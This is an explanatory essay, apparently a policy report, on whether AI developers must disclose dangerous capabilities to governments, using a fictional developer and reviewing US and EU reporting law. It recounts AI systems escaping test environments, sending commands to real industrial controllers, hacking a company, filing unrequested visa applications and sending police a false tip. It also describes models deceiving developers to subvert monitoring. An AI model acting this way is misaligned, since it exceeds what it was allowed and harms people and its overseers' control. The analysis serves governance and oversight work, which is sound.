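# When AI Developers May Withhold Dangerous Capabilities from Their Own Government

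## What it means to withhold a capability from a government

AI developers, the companies that train advanced models, test them for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause mass harm if someone misused the model or nobody controlled it. Examples include finding and exploiting software flaws and helping with work on biological weapons. The developer is usually the first to learn what its model can do, and for a time may be the only one who knows. Whether it must share that knowledge with its own government, and whether it may ever decline to, are questions of both law and political morality.

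Tarn is a fictional American AI developer whose staff use its newest, unreleased model to write code and run experiments. A test team gives the model a replica of a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that opens valves and starts pumps. Thousands of water utilities and power stations use this make of controller. The model takes control of the replica in eight out of ten attempts by exploiting two zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them. During one attempt, it also leaves the test network and sends commands to a real controller of the same make in Tarn's own cooling plant, until an engineer cuts it off. Nobody outside the company notices the incident.

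Tarn now knows that the attack works, roughly how reliable it is, and which flaws make it possible. The government knows none of this, but unlike Tarn, it can warn every utility at once, press the manufacturer for a fix, and ask its intelligence agencies whether a rival state has found the same flaws. It could also use the knowledge to attack another country's water supply, or lose it to a thief. Another developer's model may be a few months from being capable of the same attack, so the longer Tarn takes to decide, the less time there is for a warning to help.

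Tarn is a far-fetched company, but its discovery is realistic. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes a simulated seven-step attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that models in an isolated laboratory at the consultancy Booz Allen met every objective in eight scenarios and went from a breach at the network's edge to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) covers a report that Claude could help hackers plan attacks on controllers of the kind water utilities use. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that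 the security company Frenos gave ten unnamed models information about potential industrial targets and asked them for complete attack plans. Three succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts, but three others that Frenos placed at the frontier managed only 18% to 32%. A plan is much less than a breached waterworks, and the other results come from test set-ups, but together they are enough to make a discovery like Tarn's ordinary for a developer.

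### What a company can keep back, and how

"Withholding a capability" can mean withholding several different things. The most basic is the fact that the capability exists, which Tarn could send to an official this afternoon, in one sentence, without teaching anybody how to attack a pump. The measured level (eight in ten, with the time and cost of each attempt) would also let the official judge whether the threat would come only from foreign intelligence services or from small criminal gangs too. The excursion into the cooling plant, which US federal guidance of October 2026 calls a "control incident", reveals more about Tarn's control over its model than about the model's skill. The two flaws lose most of their value to an attacker once the manufacturer has issued a fix and the utilities have installed it. The weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are the capability itself.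 Whoever holds a copy can run the model without asking Tarn, and Tarn cannot take the copy back.

A reason to withhold one of these often doesn't justify withholding another. If Tarn fears that officials would use the model to attack a foreign water supply, it has grounds to withhold the weights. It has much weaker grounds for refusing to tell officials about the flaws, particularly if it reports them to the manufacturer first.

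The ways of withholding differ as well.

| Way | What Tarn does | Legal standing in the United States, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Tells no official that the capability exists | Lawful unless a disclosure duty covers it |
| Delay | Tells officials, but six months later | Lawful until a deadline passes |
| Refusal of access | Reports the capability, keeps the model and method | Lawful where access rests on agreement, unlawful against a valid legal order |
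| Refusal of use | Supplies the model to defend utilities, bars attacks on foreign ones | A matter of contract terms, which officials can reject |
| Deception | Tells officials that the model cannot do it | A federal crime if the lie is deliberate and material, even where Tarn had no duty to speak |
| Deciding not to build | Stops training, or strips the ability from the next model | Ordinarily lawful |

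Open refusal, silence and deception differ morally because each leaves the government able to do different things. When a developer openly refuses access, officials know about the decision and can respond by offering better terms, going to court, asking the legislature for new powers, or complaining to the voters. If the developer stays silent, officials can do none of this because they do not know there is a decision to contest. Deception is worse still, because officials who believe that the controllers are safe may move money and staff away from protecting them, which officials who merely lack information have no special reason to do.

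Delay is harder to classify. Taking a week to repeat the test and rule out a false alarm is ordinary care. Waiting six months for a product launch is silence, even though it is temporary. Deciding not to build the model may seem the simplest way to avoid the problem, but it is too late for Tarn to do that. If Tarn deletes the model, the two flaws will still be in the controllers, and Tarn will still know that such a model is possible.

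A recent case shows how much a government's access to a model can depend on the developer's consent. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly left the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, out of pre-release testing of its model Mythos 5.1. It was the first time Anthropic had done so, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The UK government is foreign to Anthropic, so the case is not a precedent for a developer refusing its own government.

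The line between silence and deception is less firm than the table makes it look. Suppose Tarn truthfully tells officials that the version it plans to sell refuses every request to attack a controller, and says nothing more. Whether that statement is candid or deceptive depends on how developers measure what their models can do.

### How developers measure a dangerous capability

Large developers work from published frameworks. Several of them belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the common pattern. Developers name the serious risks, set capability thresholds, test whether a model has reached them, and add safeguards when it has.

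A common test of a model's hacking ability is the cyber range. AISI describes its ranges as simulated networks that experts build, with machines, services and weaknesses arranged so that an attacker has to work through a chain of steps. Testers run the model on the range and record how far it gets and how often. In December 2026 the institute published results from its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research and, unlike earlier ranges, has no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

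Such a figure can overstate or understate a model's abilities. Zero Energy had automated protection but no human defenders, one Windows protection was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended, so a real network might have stopped them. But Zorz notes that better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the model could each have improved the results. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a corporate network and an industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used during the attack added roughly the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no plateau. Tarn's eight in ten is therefore a result for one replica at one computing budget, and an honest report would state those conditions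 along with the score.

A model's score can also vary greatly depending on whether testers run it with its safeguards. Before release, a developer trains its model to refuse harmful requests and may add filters that block dangerous questions or answers. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that governments need results both with and without these protections. The "pre-mitigation" model refuses nothing. If the developer trained skills and refusals together, it has to make this "helpful-only" version separately. Testing it estimates the worst case, in which an attacker steals the weights, retrains the model to drop its refusals, or finds a wording that gets round them (a jailbreak). Testing the "post-mitigation" model estimates what someone can extract from the released product. Both estimates are lower bounds,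 because testers may miss the best way to draw out an ability and cannot try every jailbreak.

Put together, the two results give four combinations, and each calls for something different:

- With no dangerous capability and firm refusals, the developer can probably release even the weights.
- With no dangerous capability and weak refusals, the present model may be safe to release, but the safeguards need work before a stronger one arrives.
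- With a dangerous capability and firm refusals, the developer may be able to sell access through its own servers, provided that it guards the weights closely.
- With a dangerous capability and weak refusals, it should not deploy the model in any form until it has better safeguards.

Bowen and colleagues tried the scheme on four models of the time. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated dangerous knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, mild enough that the models almost never refused them. They then had a model rewrite the questions as open requests, kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe, and counted how often each model complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o had similar knowledge, at 70% to 75% correct, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with no more than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused about as often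 as o1 but knew far less, at 45% correct. o1 would therefore have looked similar to GPT-4o on a test of knowledge alone and similar to Gemini on a test of refusals alone. The models are now outdated and the sample was small. The researchers also say in their summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), that their thresholds for "dangerous" were arbitrary. The reasoning behind the scheme does not depend on these numbers.

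Tarn's half-report is a form of deception because it misleads, even though every word of it is true. Without safeguards, Tarn's model takes over the controller eight times in ten. Suppose that with them it never does. An official who hears only the second figure will conclude that the utilities are safe from this model, but a thief or a disloyal employee could use it without the safeguards.

Some developers now publish test results from both before and after safeguards are added. Anthropic tested whether its model Opus 5 could run a covert influence campaign, and reported that the helpful-only version fell well short of doing so alone and that the fully trained version refused. Anthropic has also released a single model under two names, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with different levels of safeguards, so readers need to know which version a score comes from.

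### Why the government cannot simply look

Tarn's model is in internal deployment, which Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. The model is past development in that it does real work, but no customer has seen it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced systems will be used internally first. Kwon and Casper add that companies often run helpful-only versions internally, and may let them read private code or start training runs. The version that outsiders cannot see may therefore have the fewest restraints.

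Regulators can learn about a product on sale without its maker's help, because users complain, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors take it apart. They have no such sources for a model kept inside a company. To demand documents, they must first show that the system falls under their authority, but the evidence they need is in those documents. A power to obtain code and weights on request is of little help to officials who do not know that there is anything to request. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where American inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, where companies file their protocols before testing begins.

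Reporting laws only partly close the gap. California and New York require large developers to submit regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but these are hard to check. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) concede that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can examine the models. They think developers have little temptation to do this, because published frameworks leave a written record that regulators can later use against them. That record would deter Tarn only if it expected regulators to learn the real risks some other way.

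Outside testers see more than they used to. When Bowen and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025, government agencies and independent evaluators were mostly testing models with the safeguards on. By December 2026 AISI was testing OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit research group, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the coverage of unreleased models and another on the review a model goes through before internal deployment. In each case outsiders learned what they did because a company let them, and Tarn could choose not to.

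### The state and the public

Whether to tell the government and whether to tell the public are separate questions that can have different answers. If Tarn publishes the two flaws, it shows attackers how to exploit them. Utilities cannot respond quickly, because testing and upgrading their equipment can interrupt the water or power supply, as Sabin points out. The flaws are an information hazard, a risk of harm from the spread of true information. A confidential report to a cybersecurity agency reaches people who can organise a repair and, if the agency keeps it safe, nobody else. Bowen and colleagues propose a similar division, in which government safety institutes would receive full methods and results in confidence and then prepare summaries for the public. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish an outline and share the sensitive detail only with regulators and trusted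 evaluators.

It would also be wrong to tell some things only to the state. Suppose Tarn has reason to think that officials will stockpile the flaws for their own operations, or bury the report because it embarrasses them. A confidential notice would then leave the public no better protected and unable to object. A short public statement that a model can now break into industrial controllers, with no technical detail, would give legislators and journalists something to ask about. Publication can ensure that officials are not the only ones who know about the capability, though it cannot keep the capability secret from them.

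Three considerations conflict here. The first is loyalty, since Tarn's neighbours drink the water, its country's laws and police protect it, and its fellow citizens have some claim to a warning. The second is misuse by the state, because a reliable way into other people's pumping stations is a weapon, and governments have used weapons badly. The third is accountability, which means that whoever decides should have to answer for the decision. Accountability mostly favours telling the government, since ministers face voters and courts while Tarn's directors face shareholders. But it can favour withholding when the officials who receive the secret work out of sight of voters and courts.

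People who weigh these considerations differently reach four positions. Some think a company should tell an elected government everything. Others think it should report the capability openly but refuse certain uses. Some take the more radical view that it may keep a capability secret from the government altogether when the danger of misuse is grave enough. Others think it should disclose the capability, but through protected channels that limit who learns what and shield those who report.

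## What developers must tell governments today

As of December 2026, no federal law requires an American developer to tell the government that its model has acquired a dangerous capability. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) finds no broad duty to disclose alarming abilities or deceptive behaviour that have not yet caused concrete harm. Developers instead face state laws, European law, older rules about securities and personal data, and White House announcements of doubtful legal force. The announcements use the strongest language, but the state and European laws set most of the deadlines and fines.

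### The duty of 2023 and its revocation

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that would have covered Tarn's discovery. An executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot by itself impose duties on private companies, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president steer industry for national defence and demand information from it. He told the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from every company that was training, or intended to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. No publicly known model at the time had been trained with that much computation.

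Each company had to describe its training plans, say who held the model's weights and how it protected them from theft, and hand over the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to bring out dangerous behaviour. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had written fuller guidance, the tests that counted under Biden's order included those of whether a model could help with biological weapons, replicate itself, or discover and exploit software flaws. Tarn would have had to report its eight successes in ten attempts, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

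In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports routine. A company would tell the department every quarter if it was training a model above the threshold, planned to do so within six months, or owned a computing cluster above a set size. Officials would then send it questions, and it would have 30 days to answer. The department expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

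The trigger in this scheme was computing power, which a company knows in advance and cannot easily dispute. Officials would have questioned every company above the threshold, including those that thought they had nothing to report. Its weakness is that it would not have covered a smaller model with a dangerous capability.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finished the rule. No court had decided whether a law about defence production could support a permanent reporting duty for AI developers. States now impose most of the American reporting duties, but in December 2025 Trump ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

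### What the White House has asked for since

Trump issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order directs agencies to harden government systems against AI-enabled risks and to work with companies on AI security. As part of that work, developers may give the government and its trusted partners early access to models, but they do not have to. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* contrasts this voluntary approach with regulatory mandates. *Executive Order Promotes Public Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, urges companies to set terms on confidentiality, intellectual property,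 use and nondisclosure for anything they share. A developer legally required to share its model would have far less room to set such terms.

Companies had objected that a longer timeline would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, reportedly pushed for the voluntary approach, according to horizonlaunchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*

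Voluntary access predates the order. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, then a new unit of NIST, access to major models before and after release. The institute's successor is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term that Trump ordered agencies to use for AI in September 2026. Agreements like these tie testing to a planned release, so if Tarn deployed its model only internally for a year, the government might have no occasion to test it.

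On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and conduct, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee receive all the reports. The reports go no further than the board, so Tarn could have signed the accord, followed all four layers and told officials nothing. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, found only a vague reference to future laws or regulations.

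Ten days later, officials were using the word "mandatory". On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump had formed at the end of September, declared that all AI companies must notify the government of security incidents involving their models and fix them. Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the task force called this a national security obligation. Anthropic's disclosure that a model in testing had submitted visa applications to the State Department prompted the declaration. The task force did not specify a penalty or a means of enforcement.

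A White House task force cannot create a legal duty just by announcing one. It needs a power that Congress has granted, and an agency using such a power normally has to propose a rule and take public comments first. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". But at its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force discussed no new laws or rules. Companies may still heed the warning, because the government buys their products and can investigate them under existing law.

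The meeting did produce a plan for a reporting channel. Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, is to design it so that developers can warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force also adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Michael's post matters to a developer that fears misuse by the state, because his department would have the most use for a way to disable another country's water supply.

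On 16 October three agencies supplied the definitions that the task force had not. They were NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence as well as protecting government networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian body. In NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a control incident has two elements:

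- An AI agent takes a significant action that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed.
- The action compromises the policies, controls or security measures that the operator uses to define the task or to keep humans in charge.

An event can count as a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, distinguishes control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from ordinary cyber incidents, in which a computer system is the target.

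The agencies' ten practices run from preparation to reporting, and the ninth is to notify the government. Hoefer describes channels for sharing both incidents and near-misses with all three agencies. Companies should also preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agent did and strengthen their controls before restarting it. These practices are voluntary, as is the guidance on securing test environments issued the same day (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Six weeks later, Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, found that companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report.

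By November the administration had moved from threatening companies to offering them incentives. At a closed White House meeting on 12 November, task force officials advised agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for the next 12 months and possibly longer. Their reason was that older standards for punishing companies after cyber incidents may discourage them from sharing information (Eastland 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). Under a memo of 7 December, which gave regulators similar advice in writing, agencies should "encourage voluntary and proactive information sharing" (Geller 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). The memo also covers incidents that companies have no legal obligation to disclose, and companies remain responsible for fixing the flaws they report (Stan 2026, *President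 Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat sharing*).

Under the memo, agencies are to examine their rules and propose changes. News reports call it a safe harbour, a rule that protects those who report a problem from some penalties for it, but it gives Tarn no immunity yet. Federal regulators also cannot waive a claim by an injured customer or a state attorney general. Hoefer points out that a candid report may help a plaintiff or prosecutor by showing what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies that gave threat data to the government, but it is unclear whether it still does. Stan writes that Congress let the protection lapse in January, while Geller warns that a key law could yet expire.

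The memo also casts doubt on the October statement. If officials thought the law already required companies to report AI incidents, they had less reason to spend a year coaxing them. However, the memo covers cyber threats to industry in general, not just those from AI.

### Laws with deadlines and penalties

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act closely resembles it, but its duties begin on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a powerful general-purpose model in Europe. The table compares these laws with a federal securities rule and, in the last two rows, with the federal requests that no statute backs.

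| Source of the duty | Who tells whom | Trigger | Deadline | Penalty | Who may see the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, incidents | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations tell California's Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if it puts life at imminent risk | Up to $1 million per violation, for developers with revenue above $500 million | The office, which may inform the governor, legislature and federal government; exempt from public-records requests |
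| SB 53, internal use | Developers above the revenue line tell the same office | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | As above | The office; exempt from public-records requests |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers tell an office in New York's Department of Financial Services | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | The state office, with limits on publication |
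| EU AI Act | Providers of the most powerful models tell the European Commission's AI Office | A "serious incident" | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The AI Office and national authorities, in confidence |
| Securities rules | Listed companies tell investors | A cyber incident that is material to investors | Four business days after finding it material | Enforcement by the securities regulator | Everyone |
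| Statement of 9 October | All AI companies tell the federal government | Security incidents involving their models | Immediately | None named | Not specified |
| Guidance of 16 October | Developers tell NIST, the NSA and CISA | Control incidents and near-misses | None that binds | None | The agencies |

Much of the American legislation depends on what counts as a "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that the laws of California, New York and Illinois define it identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no injury. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test the developer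 designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena apply this definition to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Only the fourth category could apply. Public accounts did not show whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing, so they may have deceived OpenAI or may simply have used every available means to finish the task. The second condition arguably held, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The third was the hardest to satisfy, because the break-in caused limited financial loss and no physical injury. OpenAI may therefore have had no legal duty to report the incident.

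The definition also requires a company to know too much too early. To tell whether the law applies, the company must first establish whether its model deceived it and how much the danger has grown, which a report should help officials find out. When the law does apply, the report has to include little more than the date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report whatever is most likely to change officials' understanding of the risks, including unexpected evidence of advanced abilities in biology or hacking.

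SB 53's other reporting duty comes closer to that, because it does not depend on an accident. A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. But Arnold and Llerena argue that if a law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, a company has an incentive to do it less rigorously or skip it. They also criticise state laws that restrict what agencies can pass on from assessments of internal use. Under such a law, a warning might reach a state office in Illinois but not the federal officials who could act on it.

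*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing SB 53, defends the law's general design. Because AI companies hold much of the relevant expertise, California trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies gain the means to check. But the report concludes that the state still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The law is less than a year old, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works.

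Some general laws may also apply. Every state requires companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data, and listed companies are subject to the securities rule in the table. A wider federal reporting rule is nearly complete. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) describes a rule that would give operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The rule was still awaiting White House review in November, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. It would cover an attack on a waterworks, for example, but would not require anyone to report that such an attack had become possible.

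### What Europe asks for before anything goes wrong

European law requires some information earlier. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the threshold for "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model meets it if training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

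In 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign and follow to show that they comply. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. They also agree to send the AI Office a report on the model's capabilities, test results and safeguards, normally by the time they put the model on the market. Of the duties described here, this one comes closest to requiring developers to disclose a dangerous capability itself.

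The AI Act is of limited use in a case like Tarn's because it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. It is therefore debatable how much the Act requires for a model that only the developer's own staff use. The Act also excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, so a company that built an attack tool solely for a European defence ministry would not have to report it to the AI Office.

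The Commission is a foreign authority for an American developer. Arnold and Llerena point out that the Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with non-EU countries under suitable agreements. American officials could therefore, in principle, learn from the Commission what an American company had not told them.

### What Tarn would have to report

Suppose Tarn's revenue is above California's threshold and its new model exceeds both the Californian and European computing thresholds. None of the incident rules covers its main finding, the eight-in-ten result. The result is not a control incident, because the model did what its testers asked, and it is not a critical safety incident, because the model neither hurt nor deceived anyone.

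Tarn might still have to disclose part of the finding under two duties. It would have to tell the European Commission that it had a model above the threshold, which would reveal the model's size but not what it can do to a water pump. It would also have to send California its next summary of risks from internal use, perhaps three months later. If Tarn had assessed the risk that its own staff's use of the model could lead to an attack on a water system, that assessment would belong in the summary. But Tarn could decide that the serious danger lies in a future release, and mention the eight-in-ten result only vaguely or leave it out.

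The model's entry into the cooling plant was a control incident under the October guidance, and it also seems to be covered by the statement of 9 October. Tarn could ignore both without being fined.

Under SB 53, Tarn's lawyers would have to work through the same conditions as in the Hugging Face case. Commands to a real controller in a working plant are better evidence of catastrophic risk than a theft of test answers. But if the model didn't try to hide its actions, the deception condition would probably not be met. If a burst pipe had scalded the engineer who cut the model off, Tarn would have had 15 days to report a loss of control that caused bodily injury. The duty to report the same loss of control can therefore depend on whether it happens to injure someone.

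None of these rules obliges Tarn to report the two software flaws to the manufacturer or the government. Tarn could offer them to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House opened in July 2026 to gather findings about software flaws, rank them and coordinate repairs. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not direct companies to fix anything. Before handing over a working attack on water utilities, Tarn would want to know which agency would run Gold Eagle and how it would protect sensitive data, but the administration had not said either at the launch.

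The law is stricter about misleading reports than about silence. If Tarn sent officials its report on only the version with safeguards, federal prosecutors would struggle to charge it as a false statement, because everything in it is true. But California's SB 53 also prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith, so Tarn could face a fine there. Merken and Scarcella add that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, could pursue a company that misrepresents its systems' safety by concealing known weaknesses. Tarn's lawyers could reasonably conclude that an incomplete report is riskier for the company than no report, and advise it to say nothing.

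Officials can compel a developer to answer once they know enough to ask. A congressional committee can subpoena documents, and the Federal Trade Commission can order a company to file a special report. Tarn would have to comply or fight the demand in court. Until officials make such a demand, American law allows Tarn's directors to keep the eight-in-ten result largely to themselves.

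## The case for telling an elected government everything

Some legislators, officials, scholars and executives think Tarn's directors would be wrong to use that freedom. In their view, a developer that finds a dangerous capability should tell its elected government within days what the model can do, how reliably, under what test conditions and by what method. Few of them state the demand this broadly, and several want much more than information. Their four arguments concern defence, authority, lawmaking and private power.

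### Only the state can organise a defence

The argument from defence runs as follows:

1. A dangerous capability threatens people who have never dealt with the company that found it.
2. Protecting them takes measures that only a government can carry out, or carry out in time.
3. A government cannot act on a danger it does not know about.
4. Anyone who can make such protection possible at modest cost ought to do so.
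5. So the developer should tell the government promptly.

Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, made this case briefly in June 2026 when he introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act. He wanted the government to have "the information needed to act quickly", according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Developers would have seven days to report dangerous capabilities, breaches and accidents to the Commerce Department. If Tarn's model met the department's thresholds, the bill would cover the eight-in-ten result, which no incident law now in force does. *We need to know what's happening with AI*, from the newsletter Transformer, applies the same reasoning to biology, arguing that biosecurity experts and officials must hear immediately if a company learns that its model can explain new routes to a biological weapon.

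What officials would do with such reports is the subject of Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. Two of the ten authors worked at Google DeepMind, and Kolt did his work on the paper there, so it is partly a developer's view of what developers should report. It sorts the information into three kinds:

- Development and deployment covers how a company trains its models, what it is training next and where it expects people to use them. Only government would receive this, because competitors could exploit it. Officials could use it to see a capability coming and prepare standards before it arrives.
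- Risks and harms covers test results, accidents, near-misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities. Officials, independent experts and any developer that files reports of its own would receive it. National security specialists could respond by proposing further tests or new controls.
- Mitigations covers safeguards, monitoring, security standards and the screening of staff and customers. The same three groups would receive it, and officials could judge from it how likely a capability is to escape.

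Tarn's test result and the cooling-plant incident are both evidence of risk. In an appendix on cybersecurity, Kolt and colleagues list proof that a system can discover and exploit vulnerabilities, incidents in which it found new hardware vulnerabilities, and whether the developer intends the model for offensive or defensive work. They never ask for the weights.

A company can organise part of a defence, so the claim that only a government can do so is too strong. When Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, it held back general release, gave access to a handful of infrastructure providers and committed $100 million to help them. But a company cannot search intelligence files or give orders to a competitor, and it protects only the organisations it chooses. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, which describes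 the case, adds that unauthorised users reportedly gained access to the model within weeks.

### Tarn's first week

Suppose Tarn reports everything on day 1. On day 21, sooner than anyone expected, a competitor that knows nothing of Tarn's result releases a model that can carry out the same attack.

| If Tarn reports on day 1, officials can, within a week | If Tarn reports on day 30, they cannot |
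|---|---|
| Repeat the attack in a government laboratory and start the manufacturer on a fix | Give the manufacturer a head start over the competitor's customers |
| Tell utilities to take the controllers off the internet and practise running pumps by hand, without saying exactly why | Warn them before anyone attacks with the competitor's model |
| Search intelligence and network records for signs that a foreign service already uses the flaws | Search records that operators have since overwritten |
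| Ask other developers, in confidence, whether their models can do the same | Ask the competitor to postpone its release. If it published the weights, nobody can recall them |
| Question Tarn's engineers about the cooling plant while the logs are complete | Recover whatever Tarn did not keep |
| Brief congressional committees in private | Brief them before the capability is on sale |

The month's delay matters so much because a competitor is close. If no other developer had been close, officials could have taken nearly all of these steps on day 30. Tarn does not know whether one is close, and a government that can question every developer is better placed to find out. Tarn therefore has a reason to report even when delay looks harmless from inside the company.

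Even a prompt report has limits. Utilities could not safely install a fix within the week. Officials could ask the competitor to wait, but Congress has given them no clear power to force it to. Democratic congressman Ted Lieu sponsored a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Until Congress passes such a bill, part of the case for telling the government depends on powers it lacks.

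A deadline that starts on discovery also does nothing to speed up discovery. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The company noticed in late September and told the department in early October. Hoefer recounts that the police complained of a roughly two-month delay. Moran's seven-day deadline would have started only in late September, after most of that delay had passed.

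### Who may accept a risk for everyone

Even if Tarn could protect every waterworks by itself, the argument from democratic authority would still apply:

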